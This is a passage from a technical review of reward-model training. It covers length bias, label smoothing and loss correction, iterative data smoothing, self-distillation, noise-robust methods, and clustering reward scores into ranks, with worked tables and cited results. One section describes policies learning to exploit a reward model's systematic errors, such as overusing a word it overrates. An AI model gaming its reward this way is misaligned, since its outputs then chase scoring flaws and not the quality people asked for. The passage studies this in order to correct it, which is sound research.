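| Fixed penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 980 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 63.2 | 1,044 |
| Learned curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 | 757 |

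Overall agreement hardly changed. The learned curve made the reward model more accurate where people chose the shorter response and less accurate where they chose the longer one. Zhao and colleagues see this as the loss of a shortcut. That is plausible, but if people chose the longer responses for good reasons, the lower accuracy in those cases is a drawback.

The ordinary win rate is more informative here because it isn't adjusted for length. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, yet it more often chose the shorter answers from the model trained with the learned curve. The learned curve also came first with Gemma2-9B, but its length-controlled win rate was only 1.5 points above ODIN's. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a curved fit, because the methods also differ in how they train the reward model.

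A developer can also act on the training pairs instead of the scores. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how giving each pair more weight would affect a reward model's errors on a benchmark. They call this effect the pair's susceptibility. They then retrain the model with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on style. To check whether weighting by length alone would have the same effect, they also train a model with weights that depend only on the difference in word count, giving less weight to pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

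They tested both on RM-Bench, which has each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On the easy split the correct response has the more elaborate style, on the hard split the incorrect one does, and on the normal split the styles match.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
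| Weights from susceptibilities | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Weights from length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights replaced a preference for long responses with one for short responses. They raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard split but lowered it by 41 points on the easy split and by 9 points on RewardBench 2.

This was a single run with an untuned and very strong setting. By the paper's formula, the weight becomes negative once the chosen response's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above the average. The paper's method swaps the chosen and rejected responses when the weight is negative. If that rule also applied to the length-only run, it reversed many labels that may have been correct. The result shows that a length correction can overshoot badly, but a gentler one might do much better.

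### When longer answers really are better

The longer response wins 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, according to figures that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite. These figures don't show why people chose it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed responses, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria. If the criteria list what a reader needs, the longer answers are better, and at least part of the trend reflects that quality.

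In that case, removing the trend does damage. The same paper cites an experiment in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections, balancing lengths in the training data and giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

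The same problem can occur with safety questions. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and counts a full answer as right and a refusal, usually a short one, as wrong. On the easy split of these questions, the weights from susceptibilities reduced average accuracy over five runs from 96% to 52%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A correction that improves the average can fail badly on one kind of prompt, so the developer should check each kind separately.

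*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests LOWESS subtraction more directly, on mathematics problems. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. A reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, and accuracy was the share of picks with a correct final answer. Subtracting the LOWESS curve lowered accuracy in all six combinations of language model and test set, by between 1.4 and 8.4 points. For Llama-3-70B on the MATH500 problems, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 39.0%. The fixed penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

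One explanation is that very short steps often leave out reasoning, so length carries real information about correctness. But Zheng and colleagues were testing the correction as a competitor to their own method, in a setting it wasn't designed for. In the Llama example, the solutions selected after subtraction were also longer on average, which suggests the correction wasn't simply favouring brevity too much. The experiment shows that the gains on RewardBench don't carry over to every task, but not why.

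### Finding out how much of the trend is bias

The most direct way to find out whether a length trend is bias is to change only the length. Zheng and colleagues lengthened solution steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, without changing their meaning or correctness. The same reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Since the added words contained no new reasoning, the increase in score was bias.

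The developer can use the size of the increase to decide how much to subtract. Suppose padding the dishwasher answers raises their scores by 0.3 points per 100 words. The full trend is 0.5 points per 100 words, so about 60% of it is bias. Subtracting only that part gives:

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus 0.3 per 100 words | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

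The 400-word answer now ranks first, which it did not do under either the fitted values or the residuals. The developer can still use partial pooling to reduce the noise in these corrected scores.

The rewritten versions need checking, because a language model may add a useful example or drop a step. Padding can also make an answer worse to read, and if the scorer marks it down for that, the measured increase in score understates the preference for length.

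To test whether ratings across the ten levels of detail reflect detail or length, the developer can pad the level-3 answer to the length of the level-7 answer without adding information and have new raters judge both. If the padded answer gets the same rating as the level-7 answer, the raters were probably responding to length. If its rating doesn't change from before the padding, detail is the likelier cause, and the developer has a reason to keep the trend.

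The developer can also check the trend by having experts rate a random sample of answers, subtracting their ratings from the raw labels and plotting the difference against length. If both use the same scale, the slope of this plot estimates the bias, because any trend that also appears in the experts' ratings cancels out. Suppose the differences scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 20 answers at each of the five lengths, the 95% margin on the slope is about 0.17 points per 100 words, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.3. The experts may like long answers too, so an outcome, such as whether readers manage to clear the dishwasher's filter, is better evidence where one exists.

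When answers are either right or wrong, the developer can limit the length adjustment to correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity only in correct answers with rewarding it in all answers. Limiting the reward to correct answers produced higher accuracy and shorter outputs. When the reward applied to all answers, a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers.

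A developer should also check what earlier training has corrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models already trained to have no length bias, and found overcorrection. In one case, the correction raised the rank correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Subtracting a standard length penalty from such a model's scores would make the overcorrection worse.

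Length bias can also enter after scoring. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found less length bias in policies trained directly on reward scores than in policies trained on preferences derived from those scores. A developer who corrects the scores and then converts them to preferences should still check the length of the trained model's answers.

If none of these checks is possible, subtracting half the trend limits the largest possible error. In the dishwasher example, the bias could be anywhere from zero to 0.5 points per 100 words. Keeping or removing the whole trend could therefore be off by up to 0.5, but subtracting half is off by at most 0.25. That limit fails if quality falls with length while the scorer's bias raises scores with length, because the bias is then larger than the visible trend.

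## Smoothing preference labels with a model's predictions

Fitting a trend requires a covariate, but in many preference datasets no measured property of the responses explains much of people's choices. In that case, the developer can use a trained model's predictions as the smooth estimate. A reward model predicts each choice from the full text of both responses. Its prediction for one pair draws on thousands of other pairs, much as a fitted value draws on neighbouring levels of detail. Combining the prediction with the recorded choice gives a *soft label*, a preference expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

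### Uniform label smoothing

The simplest soft labels need no model. In *label smoothing*, the developer records every win as $1-\alpha$ and every loss as $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ a win becomes 0.95. If $d$ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \alpha d$$

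The second form is the ordinary log-loss plus a penalty of $\alpha$ for every point of lead. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so a flexible model can keep widening the lead without limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalized loss is lowest at a lead of 2.9 points, where the predicted chance of winning is 95%, and it rises after that.

Label smoothing does much less to correct for wrong labels. Suppose a rater clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, and the reward model already scores the item recorded as worse three points higher. The gradient, which measures how strongly training changes the score gap, is 0.95 without smoothing and 0.90 with it. This may be one reason why label smoothing brought only marginal gains in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning simulated control tasks from preferences.

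### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer has estimated the flip rate $e$ from repeated labels, *loss correction* can undo its average effect. The developer subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(d) + e\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2e} = -\log\sigma(d) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,d$$

This is label smoothing with a negative $\alpha$, so the added term lowers the loss for every point of lead instead of raising it. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for single responses marked good or bad, in which the two kinds of mistake can have different rates. The formula above is the case where both rates equal $e$.

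The next table shows both adjustments for pairs in which 90% of careful judgements would favour response A, but recording errors reverse 20% of the labels. As a result, response A wins in 74% of the recorded labels.

| | A win becomes | A loss becomes | Average label for A | Variance relative to raw labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
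| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Correction, $e = 0.2$ | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 2.78 |

Smoothing moves wins and losses closer together, which reduces the variance but pulls the average further from the true 0.90. Correction restores the right average by moving them apart, but this nearly triples the variance and would multiply it by 25 at a flip rate of 0.4.

Correction gives a smaller mean squared error than the raw labels only if the model averages over enough similar pairs, which in this example means about 14 or more. Heavy smoothing is risky when noise is high, because random flips have already pushed the average towards 0.5 and smoothing pushes it further. This doesn't change which response is ahead, so the harm is mainly that the score gaps shrink.

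The gradient of the corrected loss never drops to zero. At $e = 0.2$ it stays above 0.33 however large the lead, so a flexible model needs early stopping or a penalty on large scores. The flip rate is also easy to overstate, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for some reversals between close responses. A rate calculated from raters' agreement includes those reversals, so correcting with it counts them twice.

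### Updating the labels during training

Both adjustments treat close calls and obvious wins the same way. In 2024, several groups tried using a model's predictions to set the amount of smoothing for each pair.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses the known problem that a reward model's test loss often gets worse after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The paper reproduces the problem with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first and second responses 1,000 times but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the best fit to the data gives it an infinite lead over the other two, and a policy trained on the scores will choose it.

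Stopping early limits this damage. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, a response's score depends on its wins minus its losses, so a single comparison can't move it far. But one step may also leave the well-measured scores far from their true values. Iterative Data Smoothing is meant to allow longer training:

1. Start with the recorded labels, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
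2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Use the model to predict the probability of each recorded win.
4. Replace each label with $(1-\beta)$ times the old label plus $\beta$ times the prediction, and return to step 2.

The language-model experiments used $\beta = 0.7$. With this value, if the model gives a recorded win a probability of 0.6, the win's label changes from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. If the prediction is 0.62 after the next epoch, the label falls to 0.65. After three updates, the original label has a direct weight of 0.027.

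The method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. When two responses are compared often, their score gap approaches the right value before the labels have changed much. When they are compared only once, the label drifts towards 0.5 before the model has learned a large gap. Training has to stop early enough, because Zhu and colleagues prove that a continuous version of the procedure settles only when the score gap is zero and every label is 0.5. Training for long enough would therefore erase the preferences in the data. Their accuracy guarantee covers training runs in which the labels hardly move, so it doesn't apply to the language-model experiments, in which one update can replace 70% of a label.

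To test Iterative Data Smoothing, Zhu and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They sampled preferences from its scores on HH-RLHF responses and used them to train reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. They also trained policies against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one.

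The comparison is fair to early stopping, since both methods used their best checkpoint. But the simulated labels contained only the independent noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overfitting, but their experiments don't test the method against such bias.

### Confidence-aware smoothing

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how much smoothing a pair should get. Suppose a proportion $q$ of people prefer response A. A single label of 1 or 0 is then a noisy estimate of $q$, and the smoothing that minimises its expected squared error is

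$$\alpha^* = 2q(1-q)$$

The best amount of smoothing ranges from 0 for a unanimous preference to the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. At $q = 0.9$, it is 0.18, which reduces the squared error of one label from 0.090 to 0.058.

This advantage disappears when the model can average the labels of three or more pairs that share the same $q$. The average of the raw labels is then more accurate, because smoothing by 0.18 gives an average label of 0.76 instead of 0.90, and more labels don't reduce that bias. Huang, Sharma and Mao mention that their analysis is hard to extend beyond one example at a time, but training normally averages gradients over a batch.

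Since most pairs have a single label, $q$ is unknown. Confidence Aware Label Smoothing estimates the uncertainty from groups of pairs. It groups pairs by how far the model's predicted probability is from 0.5 and sets $\alpha$ for each group to the share of recorded labels that contradict the prediction. For example, if labels contradict 30% of the predictions between 0.7 and 0.8, the method records wins in that group as 0.70. Each $\alpha$ starts at a preset value, and the method updates the counts during training. The model has to compute the predictions anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

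The final model's predictions are conservative by design. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the model gives the preferred response only a 68% probability of winning, even with unlimited data. This keeps the responses in the same order but nearly halves the gap between their scores.

Huang, Sharma and Mao tested the method with DPO on the language models Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B, using the UltraFeedback and Orca datasets. Its answers beat those of ordinary DPO more often than they lost, with either GPT-4 or the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. They used the ArmoRM output that predicts UltraFeedback's overall score, so this judge shares a source, and possibly that source's errors, with part of the training data. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, though UltraFeedback's labels also came from a language model.

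### Preference strength from several reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the *preference strength* of each HH-RLHF training pair as the average score gap across their ten retrained reward models. It is negative when the models, on average, score the recorded loser higher. They sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group.

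The reward models trained on the two weakest groups were less accurate on the validation data than random guessing. Training on the next two groups gave about 50% accuracy, and the remaining groups gave much better models. Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups improved the models trained on them.

These results show that the weakest pairs conflict with the rest of the data, but not that their labels are wrong. The researchers selected these pairs because the predictions of models trained on the whole dataset contradicted their labels. If a fifth of the raters consistently valued something different from the majority, their pairs would produce the same pattern, and reversing the labels would remove a real minority preference from the data.

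GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the validation labels in the lowest-strength group, which is stronger evidence of errors. It agreed with 54.4% of the labels whose strength was near zero, so reversing those would gain nothing. A developer could use such figures to set soft labels, recording a win for the originally preferred response as about 0.16 in the lowest-strength group and 0.54 near zero. This keeps some weight on the original choice in case the models are wrong.

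Wang, Zheng and colleagues combined several changes. They reversed labels they judged wrong in one version and softened the labels of pairs with negative preference strength in another. They also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a larger score gap where the preference is stronger. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin reached the highest accuracy but later declined. On labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed, the versions with reversed or softened labels were more stable and better overall. A developer who tests only on raw labels could therefore reject a useful correction because the test data contain the same mistakes.

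In reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, policies trained against the ordinary and margin-only reward models drifted rapidly late in training. With the reversed or softened labels, the drift was steadier. In GPT-4's evaluations, the policies' responses improved clearly on harmful prompts but less on 100 prompts that tested helpfulness. The researchers suggest that the labels for harmful prompts may be noisier.

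Another weakness of the strength measure is that all ten models trained on the pairs they later scored. Training pulls a model's prediction towards the recorded label, so some wrong labels will look plausible. Scoring each pair with models that didn't train on it, as in cross-validation for a curve, avoids this.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

In *self-distillation*, researchers call the first model the teacher and the second, which learns from its predictions, the student. The student sees no new data, so it is surprising that it can be more accurate. Das and Sanghavi analyse the case where the student's target is a mixture:

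$$\text{target} = \xi \times \text{teacher's prediction} + (1-\xi)\times\text{recorded label}$$

Here $\xi$ is the weight on the teacher. With a single teacher, this resembles one update in Iterative Data Smoothing, but the student starts training afresh.

An unpenalised linear student would only copy its teacher, by the projection argument. With a penalty on large coefficients, their formula for linear regression has a simple reading. For each independent direction in the data, let $c$ be the penalty divided by the amount of variation in that direction, so $c$ is small where the data are informative. The teacher keeps a fraction $1/(1+c)$ of the unpenalised coefficient, and the student keeps

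$$\frac{1}{1+c}\left(1-\frac{\xi c}{1+c}\right)$$

In an informative direction with $c = 0.1$, the teacher keeps 91% of the coefficient and a student with $\xi = 1$ keeps 83%. In a weak direction with $c = 1$, the teacher keeps 50% and the student keeps 25%. The student therefore loses little of the well-measured pattern but halves what the teacher kept in the weak direction, where noise has more influence.

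A larger penalty on the teacher can't reproduce this exactly. Tripling it would also reduce the weak direction to 25%, but would reduce the informative one to 77% instead of 83%. Self-distillation helps if the true pattern lies mainly in the informative directions. Das and Sanghavi prove that it can then outperform even a teacher with the best penalty, but that in other cases it gives no improvement at any noise level.

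The best weight on the teacher, $\xi$, can exceed one. With $\xi = 1.5$, a recorded win that the teacher predicts with probability 0.6 gets a target of 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.4, which is further from the recorded label than the teacher's prediction is. This can help because the teacher trained on that same label, so its prediction contains part of the label's noise, and subtracting some of the label cancels part of that noise. As the noise grows, the cancellation becomes more valuable relative to the bias it adds, and the best $\xi$ rises.

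Das and Sanghavi tested this on image classification, training only the last layer of a network. The table shows how many percentage points the student gained over the teacher on Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, when half the labels were replaced with random wrong ones.

| Weight on teacher, $\xi$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's gain with the ResNet-34 network | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

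With another network, VGG-16, the gain was 2.0 points at $\xi = 1$ and peaked at 5.9 points at $\xi = 3.5$. The benefit depends heavily on noise. When the labels were clean, students trained only on their teachers' predictions scored 0.04 to 0.37 points lower than the teachers on all three datasets tested.

These gains may not carry over to preferences, because reversing half of all pairwise choices at random leaves no information, whereas a 257-class dataset with half its labels randomly wrong still has the correct class as by far the most common label for each kind of image.

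Das and Sanghavi's result for two classes is closer to the preference case. A teacher may fit a reversed label but predict it with less confidence than a correct one. Training a student on these predictions weakens the wrong label, so similar examples with correct labels can outweigh it. In one setting, they prove that when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are reversed, the teacher repeats every reversed label but the student gets every example right. With few enough errors the teacher is already accurate, and with too many the student fails as well. The proof assumes that examples of different classes have nothing in common and that all examples within a class are equally similar, which is rarely true of pairs of good and bad answers to the same question.

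### When predictions reinforce a mistake

A model's predictions smooth out errors that have no pattern the model can learn. If the errors do follow a pattern, the model can learn it and then treat the correct labels as noise.

Suppose many raters favour long answers, but a careful rater chooses a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one. A reward model that has learned to favour length gives the short answer a 0.3 probability of being preferred. Under Iterative Data Smoothing with $\beta = 0.7$, its label changes from 1 to 0.51. The next epoch trains on that label, and if the prediction then falls to 0.25, the label becomes 0.33. After two updates, a correct label has turned into a preference for the wrong answer. Reversing labels based on preference strength could do the same in one step. Averaging ten models wouldn't prevent this if they all favour length.

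Zhu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Bad labels from one epoch could harm the model in later ones, so at the end of every epoch they restored the checkpoint that performed best on validation data. This only protects against errors that the validation labels don't share.

With a fitted trend, the developer can see such a pattern by plotting a single curve. A reward model combines many features of the text, so finding the pattern behind its changes takes more work. The developer can list the labels that changed most and compare them by length, format, topic and rater. If most of the reversed labels had favoured the shorter response, the model may be overwriting the raters' best decisions.

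### Noise that varies between examples

More recent methods address noise that differs from one example to another. Such differences can change which response looks better. Suppose raters wrongly reject 10% of good responses, and wrongly accept 30% of bad responses that sound confident but only 5% of bad ones that sound hesitant. A confident response with a 20% chance of being good then gets a positive mark 42% of the time, while a hesitant one with a 30% chance gets one only 31% of the time, so the worse response has the higher average label. Researchers call this example-dependent noise, but in the terms used here it is partly systematic error.

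*Collaborative Reward Modeling* (2025) trains two reward models in parallel, and each selects the preference pairs that the other trains on. The two models are unlikely to memorise the same random errors, so one can filter out a wrong label that the other has already fitted. The filtering is weaker for errors that recur throughout the dataset, because both models can learn them.

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose in their work on optimal transport, leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. A pretrained language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, which stays fixed during training. The method then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching label $r_i$ to prediction $\hat r_j$ is

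$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings and $\ell$ measures the disagreement between label and prediction. A cheap match therefore needs similar texts and similar judgements. Optimal transport finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost. Normally it would have to match every label, including the wrong ones, but SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share $\kappa$. Training then reduces the cost of the matches that remain.

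Choosing $\kappa$ is difficult because it should be close to the share of correct labels, and estimates of that share, like Cleanlab's, are unreliable. If $\kappa$ is too low, the method also discards unusual but correct labels, such as a low rating for a fluent answer with one serious mistake. Pan and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error, but only for the examples the method keeps.

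CleanRM uses loss correction with separate rates for each example. A second network estimates $\mu$, the chance that raters marked a good response as bad, and $\nu$, the chance that they marked a bad response as good. From a recorded mark $r$ of 1 or 0, it calculates

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.3$, a positive mark becomes 1.17 and a negative one becomes −0.5. On average, these values equal the true label if the rates are right.

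Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine the rates for individual examples, so CleanRM also needs a small set of clean labels, from expert checks or repeated annotation. It adjusts the second network until the recovered labels, together with the embeddings of their texts, resemble the clean set. The reward model then trains with the corrected loss. Pan, Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is right on average when the rates are exact. Errors in the rates matter most when $\mu+\nu$ is close to 1, because the method then divides by a number near zero.

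The clean labels also have to represent a single correct preference. One of CleanRM's examples compares a reply offering practical help with one offering emotional support. The paper describes both as appropriate, but treats a choice of the supportive reply as noise if the true preference is for practical help. If users really do prefer different replies, a small set of expert labels could teach the reward model the experts' taste instead of removing errors.

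Both papers report better results than earlier denoising methods. Compared with a low-parameter trend, however, all these methods ask more of the developer:

| Method | What the developer must supply | Correct labels most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low-parameter trend | A covariate and a family of curves | Items far from the curve |
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | A second reward model | Pairs that both models misjudge |
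| SelectiveRM | Fixed embeddings and the share of labels to match | Labels that differ from those of similar texts |
| CleanRM | Fixed embeddings, a noise-rate network and clean labels | Labels whose estimated error rates are wrong |

SelectiveRM and CleanRM work with judgements of single responses, such as ratings or likes, so a developer with pairwise choices would have to adapt them. A large network has no parameter count that can be used as $p$ in the break-even rule, so the developer can't calculate in advance how much noise the network's predictions will remove. The developer could check whether the new labels are closer to the truth than the raw ones by comparing both with careful judgements of a few hundred examples kept out of training.

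## Smoothing the scores of a reward model

The methods in the last section change the labels that a reward model learns from. A developer can also smooth the scores of a finished reward model, but errors in those scores behave differently from errors in ratings.

Retraining a reward model with another random seed changes its scores, so part of their error comes from randomness in training. Once training ends, that part depends only on the prompt and the response, so it is systematic error.

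A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic errors. Suppose a reward model scores any answer containing the word "possibly" half a point too high. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy use the word more often. Random mistakes by human raters don't reward any habit so consistently. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the error as a learnable function of the response, and they consider the case where the error is easier to learn than quality.

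Some of these errors are simple. *One Bias After Another* reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and position with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a reward model's internal activations. Sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular model's style were hard to correct this way. A length curve like Huang and colleagues' can remove an error only if the developer has thought of the right covariate. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need a covariate.

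### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues observe that many prompts have several equally good answers. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so it ranks those answers anyway. The usual benchmarks don't measure this because they mostly test pairs in which one response is better.

They measure the two abilities separately. For responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, and a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a gap counts as a tie,

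$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid a \text{ is better}\big), \qquad S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid \text{equally good}\big)$$

$D$ is the *discriminative ability* and $S$ is the *specificity*. Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The first six people won a title and the last two didn't.

| Answer | Won | Score |
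|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

With a tolerance of 0.008, a correct answer outscores a wrong one in 7 of the 12 pairs, so the discriminative ability is 58%. There are 16 pairs of equally good answers (15 pairs of correct answers and one pair of wrong ones), and only three of them are within the tolerance, so the specificity is 19%. The two singles champions have the highest scores, and the winners of the men's doubles score no better than the people who didn't win.

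A reward model can have poor specificity even if it ranks every good response above every bad one. Suppose quality has only two levels, and the scoring error is uniformly distributed up to half the gap between them in either direction. Good responses then always outscore bad ones. Viswanathan and colleagues show that $D = 1-\epsilon^2/2$ and $S = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance as a fraction of the gap. A larger tolerance raises $S$ but lowers $D$, and their average never exceeds 5/6. If the developer instead replaces scores below the midpoint with 0 and scores above it with 1, both measures are perfect.

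That result depends on errors never pushing a score across the midpoint. With normally distributed errors, some good responses score below the midpoint and some bad ones score above it. If the gap is twice the error's standard deviation, the raw scores rank the better response higher 92% of the time, but the two-level scores do so only 71% of the time. The two-level scores also place 27% of equally good pairs a full level apart. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity still improves at any tolerance smaller than the gap, but a developer who cares more about discriminative ability may not want that trade.

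### From scores to ranks

In practice, nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each batch of responses to a prompt:

1. Score each response, and estimate the uncertainty of its score from the spread over four passes with a dropout rate of 2%.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability that the scores are less than $\Delta$ apart.
3. Merge similar responses into groups, as long as every pair within a group has a probability above $p^*$.
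4. Sort the groups by average score and replace each response's score with its group's rank.

The probability in the second step treats both scores as independent and normally distributed. If their means differ by $d$ and their standard deviations are $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, then

$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

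where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here is a batch of five Wimbledon answers with scores from another reward model, Skywork V1. The settings are the paper's, with $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$, and each score has an assumed standard deviation of 2, so $s$ is 2.83.

| | Djokovic | Strýcová | Hsieh | Cabal | Sock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | −1.3 | −1.7 | −8.2 | −15.4 | −18.8 |
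| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training signal from scores | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.12 | −0.89 | −1.37 |
| Training signal from ranks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Djokovic and Strýcová are 0.4 points apart, which gives a probability above 99%, so they merge first. Cabal and Sock also merge, at 99%. Hsieh could pair with Djokovic (86%) or Cabal (84%), but joining Cabal would also group Hsieh with Sock, and that pair has a probability of only 42%. Hsieh therefore joins Djokovic and Strýcová in the top group. The two groups can't merge, because the highest and lowest scores across them are 17.5 points apart.

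The last two rows show the effect on training with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). This algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. The raw scores push the policy much more strongly towards Djokovic than towards Hsieh, though both answers are correct. Using the ranks removes that difference. However, clustering removes only small errors. Cabal's answer is also correct, but it receives a larger penalty with the ranks than with the raw scores.

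Ranks also discard the distances between groups. Three groups with average scores of 0, 5 and 30 become 1, 2 and 3, which moves the middle group from near the bottom to halfway up. And a response's rank depends on the other responses in its batch.

The choice of $\Delta$ matters a great deal. Viswanathan and colleagues set it to 0.08 for ArmoRM, but the eight ArmoRM scores above span only 0.053. Unless the dropout standard deviations exceed about 0.02, the method would put all eight answers, right and wrong, in one group. They chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ using only 13 handwritten prompts.

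It's less clear that the dropout step matters. Four passes estimate a standard deviation only to within about 40%, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that reward models usually train without dropout, so the spread isn't an exact measure of uncertainty. Changing the number of passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, perhaps because the fixed $\Delta$ accounts for most of the method's effect. They didn't test this by including a method that groups scores by distance alone.

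### Results on ties

The Ties set of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They tested four reward models and rescaled the scores for each prompt, with a tolerance of 0.10. The last two columns give RewardBench 2's own accuracy measure, the share of prompts where every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

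| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered | Accuracy, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Specificity rose for every model, and so did the average of the two new measures. The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest, which fits the Skywork models better than GRM, which lost 14 points. The accuracy measure is much stricter, because a prompt fails if even one right answer is merged with a wrong one. This measure matters to a developer who uses scores to choose a single best response, since a tie leaves the choice to chance.

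The gains for Skywork V1 are also uncertain. In the separate comparison of dropout passes, its specificity with four passes was 43.6, barely above the raw 42.4.

### Reinforcement learning with ranks

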